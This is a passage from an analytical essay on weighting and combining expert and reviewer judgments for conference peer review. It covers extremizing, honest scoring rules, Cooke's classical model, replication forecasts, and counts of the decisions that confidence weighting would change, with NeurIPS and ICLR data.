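*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also finds that when forecasters share information, the average should sometimes be made less confident. It connects this with the finding that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters, who are good at sharing what they know. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast needs little extremizing when it comes from close collaborators and a lot when it comes from very different sources. By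 this standard, the average judgment of reviewers who have read and discussed the same paper should be extremized very little.

Extremizing can move the answer in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose 10% of claims of some kind are true, and two experts with separate evidence each give one of these claims a 20% chance. Each expert's evidence raises the odds by a factor of 2.25. Together they raise the odds by a factor of about 5, so the right answer is 36%. Doubling the average log-odds instead gives 6%, because it counts the low base rate twice, once for each expert.

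The case for extremizing is therefore weaker for a single claim than for a large set of ordinary forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, in a model of well-calibrated forecasters with partly different information, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm. A chair should still be wary of it, especially for rare events.

### Reasons to overstate confidence

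If reporting higher confidence gives reviewers more influence, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the critic who gave our paper a 3 has a true confidence of 3. With the confidence grades as weights, the paper would score 5.38 and be accepted. The critic can lower the score to 5.11 and get the paper rejected by reporting a confidence of 4.

If the other reviewers also report a 5 to gain influence, their weights become equal and the rule turns back into a plain average, except that anyone who answers honestly counts for less. MacKay and colleagues warn that their method also gives more weight to people who claim unwarranted confidence, and suggest that assessors' confidence may need calibrating.

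Some people will also exaggerate without meaning to. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, argue that letting experts weight themselves worsens the usual problem of overconfidence. They also cite research in which women rated their own expertise lower than men did. At the Irish economics conference described earlier, women reported more confidence than men, so the direction of the difference seems to depend on the setting. In either case, confidence weighting gives more influence to the group that rates itself higher.

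Scoring rules can make honesty the best policy. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a probability $b$ that a claim is true but reports $p$. The expected Brier score is:

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

Since lower scores are better, the reviewer does best by reporting $p = b$. A reviewer who is 70% confident expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.2725 for reporting 95%. Some other measures of accuracy reward overstated confidence. If the penalty were the absolute distance between the report and the outcome, the same reviewer would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

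A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against, and the expert has to care about the score. More precisely, *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) requires the score's value to the expert to rise in proportion to the score. A prize for the single best forecaster breaks this condition because it can reward a long shot.

The expert must also have no stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows that experts who care what the decision-maker does will usually have a reason to misreport under ordinary scoring rules. In the example above, claiming 95% worsens the reviewer's expected score by 0.0625. If getting a rival's paper rejected is worth more than that to the reviewer, they will still exaggerate. Boutilier proposes compensating experts for how the decision affects them, but this requires knowing how much they care about each possible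 decision. A decision-maker who knows this only roughly can limit the incentive to misreport but not remove it.

When experts answer many questions, a panel can weight them by their past scores, as in performance weighting. The rule for updating the weights affects whether experts have an incentive to report honestly. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) calls an update rule incentive compatible if experts always maximize their expected weight by reporting their true beliefs. Multiplying each weight by 1 minus a fraction of the squared error has this property, because the expected weight is highest when the expected Brier score is lowest, which is when experts report their true beliefs. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) gives examples in which experts gain influence by misreporting under standard update rules, and proposes alternatives that prevent this.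 Neither approach by itself prevents a group of experts from colluding.

Another option is to have people bet on their judgments. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a scheme in which language models bet on each prediction, and the size of the bet becomes the prediction's weight in a linear or logarithmic average. This can discourage bluffing, but it again needs an outcome to settle the bets.

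Conferences rarely have outcomes to check reviewers' judgments against, so they can't score most confidence reports. They could create a few by adding papers from the planted-error test proposed earlier to reviewers' ordinary assignments and scoring the probabilities reviewers give for them. Reviewers wouldn't know which papers were being scored, so they would have some reason to be honest about all of them. But each reviewer would see very few of these papers, and a reviewer determined to get a rival's paper rejected might still take the risk.

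## Testing weights against a plain average

A chair who has picked a weighting formula can test it on claims whose outcomes are known. The natural baseline is the plain average, which needs no data about the reviewers and did about as well as confidence weighting in the football, election and moon-survival studies.

### How to run the test

The chair shouldn't use the same claims to set the weights and to test them. If ten people each guess ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get seven or more right. Giving that person extra weight would improve the group's record on those ten tosses but wouldn't help it predict the next ten.

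So the chair splits the claims into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. For each test claim $j$ with outcome $y_j$, let $\bar{p}_j$ be the plain average of the panel's probabilities and $p_{w,j}$ the weighted average. The gain from weighting is the difference in squared error:

$$d_j = (\bar{p}_j - y_j)^2 - (p_{w,j} - y_j)^2$$

The mean of $d_j$ over $m$ test claims is the improvement in the Brier score. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% interval is roughly the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{m}$. Taking the difference claim by claim helps because it largely cancels the difficulty of claims that are hard for everyone.

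Suppose weighting improves the Brier score by 0.010 on 40 test claims, and $s$ is 0.08. The interval runs from −0.015 to 0.035, so weighting may well be making the forecasts less accurate. The chair would need about 500 test claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.010.

The result of a single split can be due to luck, so researchers usually try many. One common method leaves out one question at a time, but Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that it is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so the group's forecast is 50%. If we leave out one of the tails, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the group's forecast for heads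 rises to 68%. We then test the group on the missing tail, which it gives only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the group does badly on all ten tosses. The bias is real, but the example also shows how much one outcome can change weights based on a short record.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known form of performance weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for panels that estimate uncertain quantities. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains it in detail.

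The organiser first writes calibration questions from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. A panel on AI progress might have to predict the best scores on a dozen benchmarks next quarter. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, so that the truth should have a 5% chance of being below the first number and a 5% chance of being above the last. The experts answer the questions the panel cares about in the same format. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane would use at least 15.

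The first score is statistical accuracy. An expert's three percentiles create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares $p_k$, and let $s_k$ be the share of the $M$ true answers that fell in range $k$. The mismatch is:

$$2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

For a perfectly calibrated expert, this number roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the probability that such an expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, with better records scoring higher.

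The second score, informativeness, measures how much more concentrated an expert's answer is than an even spread over all the plausible values. If $r_k$ is the fraction of the plausible values that lies in range $k$, the score for one question is:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

The expert's overall score is the average over the questions. For a percentage between 0 and 100, the answer "40, 50, 60" scores about 1.15 and the vaguer "30, 50, 70" scores 0.55. The answer "15, 17, 75" covers a wider range than either but also scores about 1.15, because it puts nearly half the probability between 15 and 17.

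An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. Usually, the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the calibration questions. Here is an example with three experts, ten questions and a cut-off of 0.05.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
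| True answers in each range | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Weight | 56% | 44% | 0% |

Expert C was by far the most confident, but six of the ten true answers fell outside C's intervals. Even without the cut-off, C would have received less than 1% of the weight. Statistical accuracy often differs by a factor of 10,000 or more between the best and worst members of a panel, so narrow intervals matter only among experts with similar accuracy.

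Small differences in statistical accuracy mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same records as A and B. Their answers were identical, except that four of the second expert's best estimates were exactly right. When the true value equals the best estimate, the model counts it as falling in the second range. This made the second expert's record look unbalanced and cut the score from 0.83 to 0.39.

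One version of the model also uses confidence on individual questions. An expert who gives a wide interval on one question loses weight on that question only, so experts can signal when they know little about a question. Confidence adds little weight if the expert has a poor record. Hanea and Nane compared this version with fixed weights in 74 studies, using the same questions to set and test the weights. Varying the weights by question made the panel more informative in 57% of studies but improved its calibration in only 21%.

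### The record on held-out questions

Colson and Cooke tested the classical model on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to airport safety. In each study, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. They scored the combined panel as they would an individual expert, by multiplying statistical accuracy by informativeness.

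Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001. The performance-weighted score was typically 1.44 times the equally weighted one. Using the same questions to set and test the weights gave a ratio of 3.36, so a chair who did not test the weights on separate questions would greatly overestimate the benefit.

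*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting beat equal weighting, the plain average, in 42 of them. It won because its distributions were more informative, even though equal weighting had higher average statistical accuracy (0.54 compared with 0.43). More informative distributions help a panel whose plain average is too vague to act on. A safety panel worried mainly about outcomes outside its stated range might reasonably prefer the plain average.

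These tests also judge the weights by the score that the weights are designed to raise, and the inventor of the method co-wrote both papers. Earlier tests by other researchers, which left out one question at a time, had mixed results. Clemen found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, but the result was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke attribute the mixed results to bias in the leave-one-out method and point out that Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software.

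Performance weighting's good average record doesn't guarantee that it will work for a particular panel. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weighting scored 0.61 and equal weighting 0.36 on the questions used to set the weights. On held-out questions, it scored less than half as much as equal weighting. Colson and Cooke found that neither the number of experts nor the number of calibration questions predicted how well the weights would do. The best predictor was the statistical accuracy of the panel's best expert.

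The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions as a training set. Only eight experts received any weight in any of these splits, and for seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which questions were chosen. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test supports the method in general but can't validate one panel's weights.

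Still, some experts seem to be consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If the differences between the real experts were just luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have been higher than 95% of the shuffled panels' in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20.

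Reweighting a panel can't do much about an error that all its members make. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the truth fell within each expert's stated distribution in the ice-sheet study. The question explained 55% of the variation, and the expert explained less than 2%. On some questions nearly everyone was too high, and on others nearly everyone was too low.

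### Errors in the best estimate

Many committees want only a single number, so Cooke and colleagues also compared how far each method's best estimate and a plain average of the experts' medians were from the truth. They report that the best performance-weighted estimates were "58% closer" to the truth, meaning that the plain average's error was typically 1.58 times as large. Weighting therefore removed about 37% of the error.

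| Best estimate | Reported improvement | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 22% |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43% | 30% |
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% |

Combining the experts' full distributions before taking the median achieves over half of the largest gain without any weights. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, two experts have best estimates of 1 and 9 and the same relative uncertainty. The average of their medians is 5, but the median of their combined distribution is only 3, because the expert who says 9 spreads the probability over a much wider range. Compared with an equally weighted panel combined this way, performance weighting removes about 18% of the error. That figure is probably too high, because the same questions appear to have been used both to set the weights and to test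 them.

The cut-off may even make point estimates worse. In Nane and Cooke's analysis of the same 49 studies, the typical error was 95% of the true value with equal weights, 73% with performance weights that varied by question, and 84% when those weights also had an optimised cut-off. The cut-off did raise median statistical accuracy from 0.49 to 0.64. A chair who needs good point estimates should probably be reluctant to give anyone zero weight.

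### Cost and transfer to new questions

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef forecasts described earlier. The median score of the eight groups rose from 0.41 with equal weights to 0.60 with the best performance weights. Calibration did not improve, so the gain again came from more informative distributions. In some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of a typical individual. The study had no separate test questions, so the true benefit may be smaller.

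They also describe how hard it was to find calibration questions. The reef is closely monitored, but few questions about its future could be answered within three to six months. Questions about existing data are easier to write, but experts working from home can look up the answers. They conclude that performance weighting can help, though nobody can guarantee this in advance, and that the decision-maker has to judge whether it is worth the effort.

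Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work goes into writing clear questions, which any panel should do anyway. This is a fair answer for a panel that spends months on one important problem, but it doesn't help a conference, where answering 15 calibration questions would be a large extra task for someone reviewing five papers.

The more serious objection for AI research is that a good record on one kind of question may not transfer to another. Hemming and colleagues say we don't know how much calibration questions can differ from the real ones before they stop being useful. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may therefore have no special skill at judging whether a safety method will work on future models, and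 a panel has no quick way to check this.

Performance weights may also add little once organisers have selected good experts and let them talk. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, studied 150 people who used the IDEA protocol to forecast political, economic and military events for a US intelligence agency's tournament. The organisers put the best forecasters from one year into a single group the next year. That group did better than the others, though in 2013–14 the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting its members with the classical model improved its forecasts slightly more, but this gain was also not significant. A small gain is about what we should expect, because proven forecasters differ less from one another in skill.

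The tournament also gave little support to weighting by confidence. Participants gave an interval around each probability. Among the 53 who answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between interval width and accuracy. People who posted more comments and shared more sources during the discussion were noticeably more accurate. They may have been more interested or better informed, but if a chair has no calibration questions, participation looks like a better clue to accuracy than confidence.

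### Forecasts of replication

The closest test on research claims comes from SCORE, a large US programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science that published its main results in April 2026. Two teams forecast whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate, and *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks their forecasts against 37 replications. One team, Replication Markets, had people answer surveys and trade assets whose value depended on the replication results, and read the market prices as probabilities. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined the members' individual estimates.

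| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Median accuracy (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

An AUC of 0.76 means that a claim that replicated had a 76% chance of getting a higher forecast than one that didn't. Accuracy is the share of claims for which a team correctly predicted whether they would replicate. Both teams clearly did better than guessing, but much worse than the repliCATS groups in the validation study described earlier, which had an AUC of 0.94.

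One team got 27 of the 37 claims right (73%) and the other got 25 (68%), a difference of only two claims. The 95% interval for 25 out of 37 runs from about 51% to 80%, so this test can't show which method is better.

Market prices weight people's judgments by confidence and past performance, because people who feel sure can bet more and people who have won before can have more to bet with. If this weighting were a big improvement on group discussion, we might expect the market to have a higher AUC, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence against this weighting, because the two methods had different participants as well as different rules.

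The choice of rule within a team could matter more than the choice between teams. Researchers have tried 38 rules for combining the repliCATS answers, including ones based on interval width. The team's accuracy ranged from 59% to 78%, or from 22 to 29 correct claims. This seems to be the range across different rules, since the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 76% and 78% as the success rates of the two teams' best metrics. (It assigns those two figures to the teams the other way round.)

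Choosing the best rule after seeing the results is another way of testing on the training set. Suppose 38 rules each had a 68% chance of classifying any claim correctly and made independent errors. The luckiest would probably get about 31 of the 37 claims right, or 84%. Real rules all use the same answers, so their scores would vary less by chance, but luck could still explain much of the range. A team that wanted to use the rule that scored 78% would first have to test it on new claims.

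*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* compared many such rules on three sets of forecasts. Some rules gave more weight to people with narrower intervals, others to people who knew more about the topic or were readier to change their minds. Most of the rules had very similar accuracy, although the majority beat a simple average. Weights like these may therefore improve on a simple average, but 37 replications are far too few to identify the best ones.

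SCORE also gives reason to doubt that one set of weights would work for every kind of judgment. The programme checked whether findings held up with new data, with the same data and analysis, and with the same data and different reasonable analyses. The Center for Open Science reports that these measures were only weakly related to each other. Someone who predicts replications well could therefore be only average at spotting results that depend on one choice of analysis.

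### Weights from agreement with other reviewers

Conferences rarely have replications or calibration questions, so they need another measure of a reviewer's track record. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* tested two at a 2023 neuroscience conference. Weighting reviewers by how well they had agreed with others in the past cut the error of the combined scores by 16%, from 0.0554 to 0.0464, but weighting them by their standing as authors did not reduce it.

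The first result is encouraging if reviewers mostly make independent mistakes, because those who often agree with the rest are then probably less erratic. But error was measured as distance from the community's average score, so agreement with other reviewers was used both to set the weights and to test them. The result for authors has the same problem.

Suppose a paper deserves a 5, but most of the community likes its fashionable method and would give it a 6. Three reviewers give it a 6 and one gives it a 5, so the plain average is 5.75. If the reviewer who gave the 5 has often disagreed with the others and gets a quarter of the weight that each of them gets, the average becomes 5.92. The weighting reduces the error relative to the community's score from 0.25 to 0.08, but increases the error relative to the score the paper deserves from 0.75 to 0.92.

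## Counting the decisions that weights change

Most conferences can't test their weights against outcomes, but any chair can count how many decisions the weights would change. The count shows how much the choice of rule matters compared with the luck of which reviewers a paper gets, but it doesn't show which decisions are right.

### How to count

The chair should choose two rules before seeing any results, such as a plain average and a confidence-weighted one. The rest takes four steps:

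1. Score every paper under both rules, using the same reviews, preferably from before discussion.
2. Rank the papers under each rule and accept the same number from the top of each ranking.
3. List the papers that are accepted under one rule and rejected under the other.
4. Keep the rule the same, replace the reviewers, and count how many decisions switch.

Suppose four papers compete for two places, and the weights are the confidence grades.

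| Paper | Ratings (confidence) | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (3), 6 (4), 6 (3) | 6.67 | 6.60 |
| B | 6 (2), 6 (3), 5 (5) | 5.67 | 5.50 |
| C | 8 (5), 5 (4), 3 (2) | 5.33 | 6.00 |
| D | 5 (4), 3 (4), 5 (3) | 4.33 | 4.27 |

Papers A and B are accepted under the plain average, and A and C under the weighted one, so the decisions on B and C change. Keeping the number of acceptances fixed matters because confident reviewers tend to give lower scores, so weighting lowers averages overall. If the acceptance threshold stayed the same instead, some decisions would change only because the conference was accepting fewer papers.

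The first three steps take little work. HotCRP, a program for managing conference reviews, can calculate both averages. The fourth is harder because conferences rarely review a paper twice, but a chair can get a rough answer by splitting the reviews they already have. For 18,740 ICLR papers, Huang randomly divided each paper's reviews into two pairs and applied the same decision rule to each pair. The pairs led to different decisions on 29.6% of papers. This figure is inflated by the use of two reviews, which are noisier than a full panel, but lowered by the discussion the reviewers in both pairs had about the paper.

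In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) analyzed reviews from AAAI 2021, another large AI conference. They took papers with more than three reviews and calculated the confidence-weighted average score for every possible set of three. For papers near the acceptance line of about 6.4, the average could vary by up to 2 points depending on the set.

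### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has carried out the fourth step directly by sending some of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence) describes the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment.

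| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if both had picked at random | 38.7% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee accepted about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it depends on only about 40 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence put the true share between 38% and a little over 60%.

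The 2021 figure of 23.0% makes the process look slightly more consistent than it was. Huang points out that 118 of the 882 papers were withdrawn, so the committees could not disagree about those. They disagreed on 26.6% of the other 764 papers.

Many of these disagreements were about borderline papers. The 2021 committees could mark papers that might be "bumped" up or down. If we count those papers as consistent, disagreement falls to 16.0%. In the organisers' survey, 48% of answers were that the paper was borderline.

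Huang estimated disagreement at ICLR by simulating pairs of committees from each year's final scores. For 2025, the simulated committees disagreed on 30.3% of papers with two reviewers each, 26.7% with three and 24.2% with four. These estimates may be too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for committees of four at NeurIPS 2021, where the real figure was 26.6%. The simulation assumed that area chairs, who recommend a decision on each paper after reading its reviews, would always recommend the same decision from the same scores. Adding some randomness to their recommendations raised the estimate to 25.7%.

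### How far weights move a score

We can now compare these redraws with the effect of weights. As before, treat each of a paper's $n$ ratings as its quality plus an independent error $e_i$, this time with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every reviewer. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so quality cancels when we subtract the plain average from the weighted one:

$$\bar r_w - \bar r = \sum_i \left(w_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)e_i$$

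If confidence is unrelated to the errors, this difference averages zero and has variance:

$$\sigma^2\left(\sum_i w_i^2 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

When ratings from four reviewers with confidence 5, 4, 3 and 2 are weighted by confidence, the squares of the normalized weights sum to 54/196, or 0.2755. This is 0.0255 more than the 1/4 for equal weights. The variance among first-round ratings of the same paper at ICLR 2025 was 2.05. The difference between the weighted and unweighted averages therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.05 \times 0.0255}$, or about 0.23 points.

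Four new reviewers would change the average much more. The difference between the averages of two independent panels has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 2.05/4}$, or about 1.01 points.

The ratio between the two equals the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean and by $\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.23 for this panel. It doesn't depend on how many reviewers there are or how much they disagree, so a chair can work it out from the confidence grades alone.

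To count the decisions these movements change, we also need to know how far apart papers' scores are. The table uses the variance between papers at ICLR 2025 (0.49) and an acceptance rate of 32%, and assumes that scores are continuous and follow a bell curve.

| Change | Typical movement in a paper's average | Decisions that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Grades as weights, confidence 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.23 | 6.4% |
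| Grades as weights, confidence 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.08 | 2.4% |
| Four new reviewers | 1.01 | 30% |

With four new reviewers, about 53% of the accepted papers would be accepted again, almost the same share that Arbuzov and colleagues found in their simulation of that year. At an acceptance rate of 24%, the same calculation predicts that 26% of decisions would switch, which is close to the NeurIPS results. So weighting changes at most about a fifth as many decisions as new reviewers would. The fraction is probably smaller, because reviewers on many panels report confidence levels that are closer together than 5, 4, 3 and 2.

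Confident reviewers seem to be harsher, so the assumption that confidence is unrelated to the errors is not quite right. The 0.7-point gap at ICLR from 2017 to 2019 is about 0.18 points per grade of confidence. If the whole gap is harshness, weighting lowers our panel's average by another 0.06 points. That shift is small, but unlike the random part, it is always downward. A paper whose reviewers all report the same confidence loses nothing, so some places would move from papers with mixed panels to papers with uniform ones.

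Harshness causes a bigger problem in the unweighted average, where a paper whose reviewers have confidence 5, 5, 4 and 4 would score 0.35 points lower than an equally good one whose reviewers have 3, 3, 2 and 2. A chair worried about harsh experts should therefore correct the scores for harshness, as MacKay and colleagues do, whether or not the chair also weights them by confidence.

Some of a reviewer's confidence also seems to come from the paper itself. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average confidence in a paper correlated at 0.39. For accepted papers, average confidence predicted later citations better than average quality scores did (correlations of 0.25 and 0.05). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also get cited more. Confidence weighting can't use this information because it only compares reviewers of the same paper.

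To assess whether the switches also improve the accepted list, we can calculate the error variance of a panel's average as a multiple of the variance in quality. This assumes that the 2025 noise figures for confident and less confident reviewers (3.93 and 5.10) measure accuracy and that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Panel with confidence 5, 4, 3 and 2 | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.13 |
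| Grades as weights | 1.16 |
| Weights based on noise | 1.11 |
| Plain average with a fifth reviewer of average noise | 0.90 |

Using the grades as weights would change 6% of decisions and make the list very slightly worse, because the grades exaggerate the difference between reviewers. Even the best weights would reduce the error variance by less than 2%, whereas adding a fifth reviewer would reduce it by 20%.

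### Ties at the acceptance line

Weighting changes the decision on a paper only if it moves the paper's average by more than the paper's distance from the acceptance line. The average typically moves by 0.23 points, so weighting will almost never change the outcome for a paper that is a full point above or below the line. The changed decisions are mostly on papers close to the line, where reviewers also give the least guidance. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper whose quality was exactly at the cutoff had about a 40% chance of acceptance.

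ICLR 2027 made this problem worse by using only four ratings, 1 to 4, and mostly three reviews per paper. In the simulation, 17% of papers were above the acceptance line and another 21% were exactly on it, at an average of 2.33. The line would be at 2.33 for any acceptance rate from about 17% to 38%. At a rate of 32%, the tied papers would fill places equal to 15% of all submissions, but a plain average can't rank them.

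The real first-round ratings contain these ties too. For 8,557 papers, the three scores added up to seven, and 7,667 of those papers had the scores 2, 2 and 3. If the confidence grades are the weights, a paper with these scores rises above its unweighted average of 2.33 whenever the reviewer who gave the 3 is more confident than the average of the other two. If that reviewer reports a confidence of 4 and the others report 3, the weighted average is 2.40. If that reviewer reports 3 and the others report 4, it is 2.27.

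Much milder weights would break these ties in the same way. Weights that rose evenly from 0.8 at confidence 1 to 1.2 at confidence 5 would barely change any average, but they would still lift the same papers above 2.33. The calculation for continuous scores therefore applies poorly to a conference with a coarse scale. A chair who adopts mild weights because they seem harmless might find that a one-point difference in confidence decides thousands of cases.

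Ties also complicate the switch count. If a chair breaks them at random, running the plain average twice on the same reviews would switch about 9% of all decisions. The chair should report this figure next to the count, without subtracting it, so that readers don't mistake random tie-breaking for an effect of weighting.

Better ranking rules can't recover much of the information that a coarse rating scale loses. When Arbuzov and colleagues ranked papers by their model's best estimate of quality instead of by average rating, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance rose only from 58.5% to 58.7%. Even if reviewers made no errors, ties on the four-point scale would limit that share to 77.5%.

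### What area chairs do with the scores

All of these simulations turn scores into decisions mechanically, but area chairs also read the reviews and use their own judgment. ICLR tells them that reviewer scores are "not the only metric". In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs say they often accepted papers that area chairs had fought for despite disagreement among reviewers. They also say they rejected some highly rated papers after area chairs found serious problems that the reviewers had missed.

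In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) predicted 91% of decisions on ICLR papers from 2021 to 2025 using scores alone. The other 9% were not all overrides, because some of those papers were presumably so close to the line that the scores favoured neither decision. Wen finds that a single low score often seems decisive in these cases, even when the average is fairly high.

At ICLR 2025, papers with one first-round review well below the others were accepted more often than other papers with the same average score (35% compared with 29%). Of the papers with one low review, 53% were accepted when the low-scoring reviewer later raised the score, and 19% when the reviewer didn't. A low score that remains after discussion may well point to a real flaw, although some reviewers may have raised their scores because the paper was already heading for acceptance.

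It is unclear whether area chairs give more weight to confident reviewers. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in average reviewer confidence between accepted and rejected ICLR papers with average scores between 5 and 6. But this test would miss an area chair who always sided with the most confident reviewer. That chair would accept or reject each paper depending on whether that reviewer favored acceptance, so average confidence could be the same in both groups. A better test would check whether accepted papers have higher confidence-weighted average scores than rejected papers with the same unweighted average.

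ICLR had to rely on area chairs even more than usual in 2026, after someone released the names of many authors and reviewers during the discussion period and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. According to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026), the conference restored the scores from before discussion, assigned new area chairs and asked them to judge how the discussion would have ended. ICLR considers this effective because acceptance depended on reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years. That suggests overall standards held, but it doesn't show that the same papers would have been accepted. The two NeurIPS committees in 2014 accepted similar numbers of papers, 43 and 44, but agreed on only 22.

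The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks came closest to using the procedure described above. Scarpiniti and Comminiello (2026), in *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process*, explain that its main score was already confidence-weighted, with weights from 0.8 to 1.2. The chairs combined this score with the area chair's recommendation and ranked the papers. They then made a second ranking from scores adjusted for each reviewer's harshness. If a paper was accepted or rejected under both rankings, that decision stood. Otherwise, the chairs read the reports.

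This is a sensible way to use two rules, but Scarpiniti and Comminiello don't say how many papers switched. The comparison was also between adjusted and unadjusted scores, so it wouldn't show the effect of the confidence weights. With these weights, our panel's average would typically move by only about 0.08 points on ICLR's scale.

No conference seems to have published how many of its decisions would differ between a confidence-weighted and an unweighted average, though anyone could count them from ICLR's public data. AAAI 2021 used confidence-weighted scores, and Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that it accepted many papers below its score cutoff and rejected many above it.

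### When two defensible rules disagree

If a chair chose two reasonable rules in advance and they disagree about a paper, the existing reviews aren't enough to decide it, and the chair should ask for another from someone who hasn't seen them. One more review typically changes a four-review average by about 0.32 points, which will often move the paper well away from the acceptance line. Leyton-Brown and colleagues also concluded that extra reviews were most useful for papers near the line.

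Getting one more review for each switched paper would be practical if the list were short. If 6.4% of the 11,423 papers at ICLR 2025 had switched, this would have required about 730 reviews. At three hours per review, that is roughly one working year, compared with 17 for an extra review of every paper. An extra review of each of the 8,557 tied papers at ICLR 2027 would take about 13 working years, so a finer rating scale would be a better first step.

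When there is no time for another review, or the new review leaves the rules in disagreement, the chair should record the case as undecided and report both scores. A panel judging a safety claim can publish that result. A conference still has to fill its places, so an area chair may have to decide, but the record should show that the decision was a judgment call. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that area chairs at NeurIPS 2021 could already mark themselves as unsure on their form, and were asked to justify any decision the reviews didn't support.

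## Using one AI model as a reviewer

A chair who needs one more review of a paper can now get it from an AI model within minutes. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, generated 900 reviews for about $300, or 33 cents each. An AI model will give a confidence score along with its rating, but a chair can't assume that a confidence score of 4 means the same from a model as from a person.

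### Three sources of confidence

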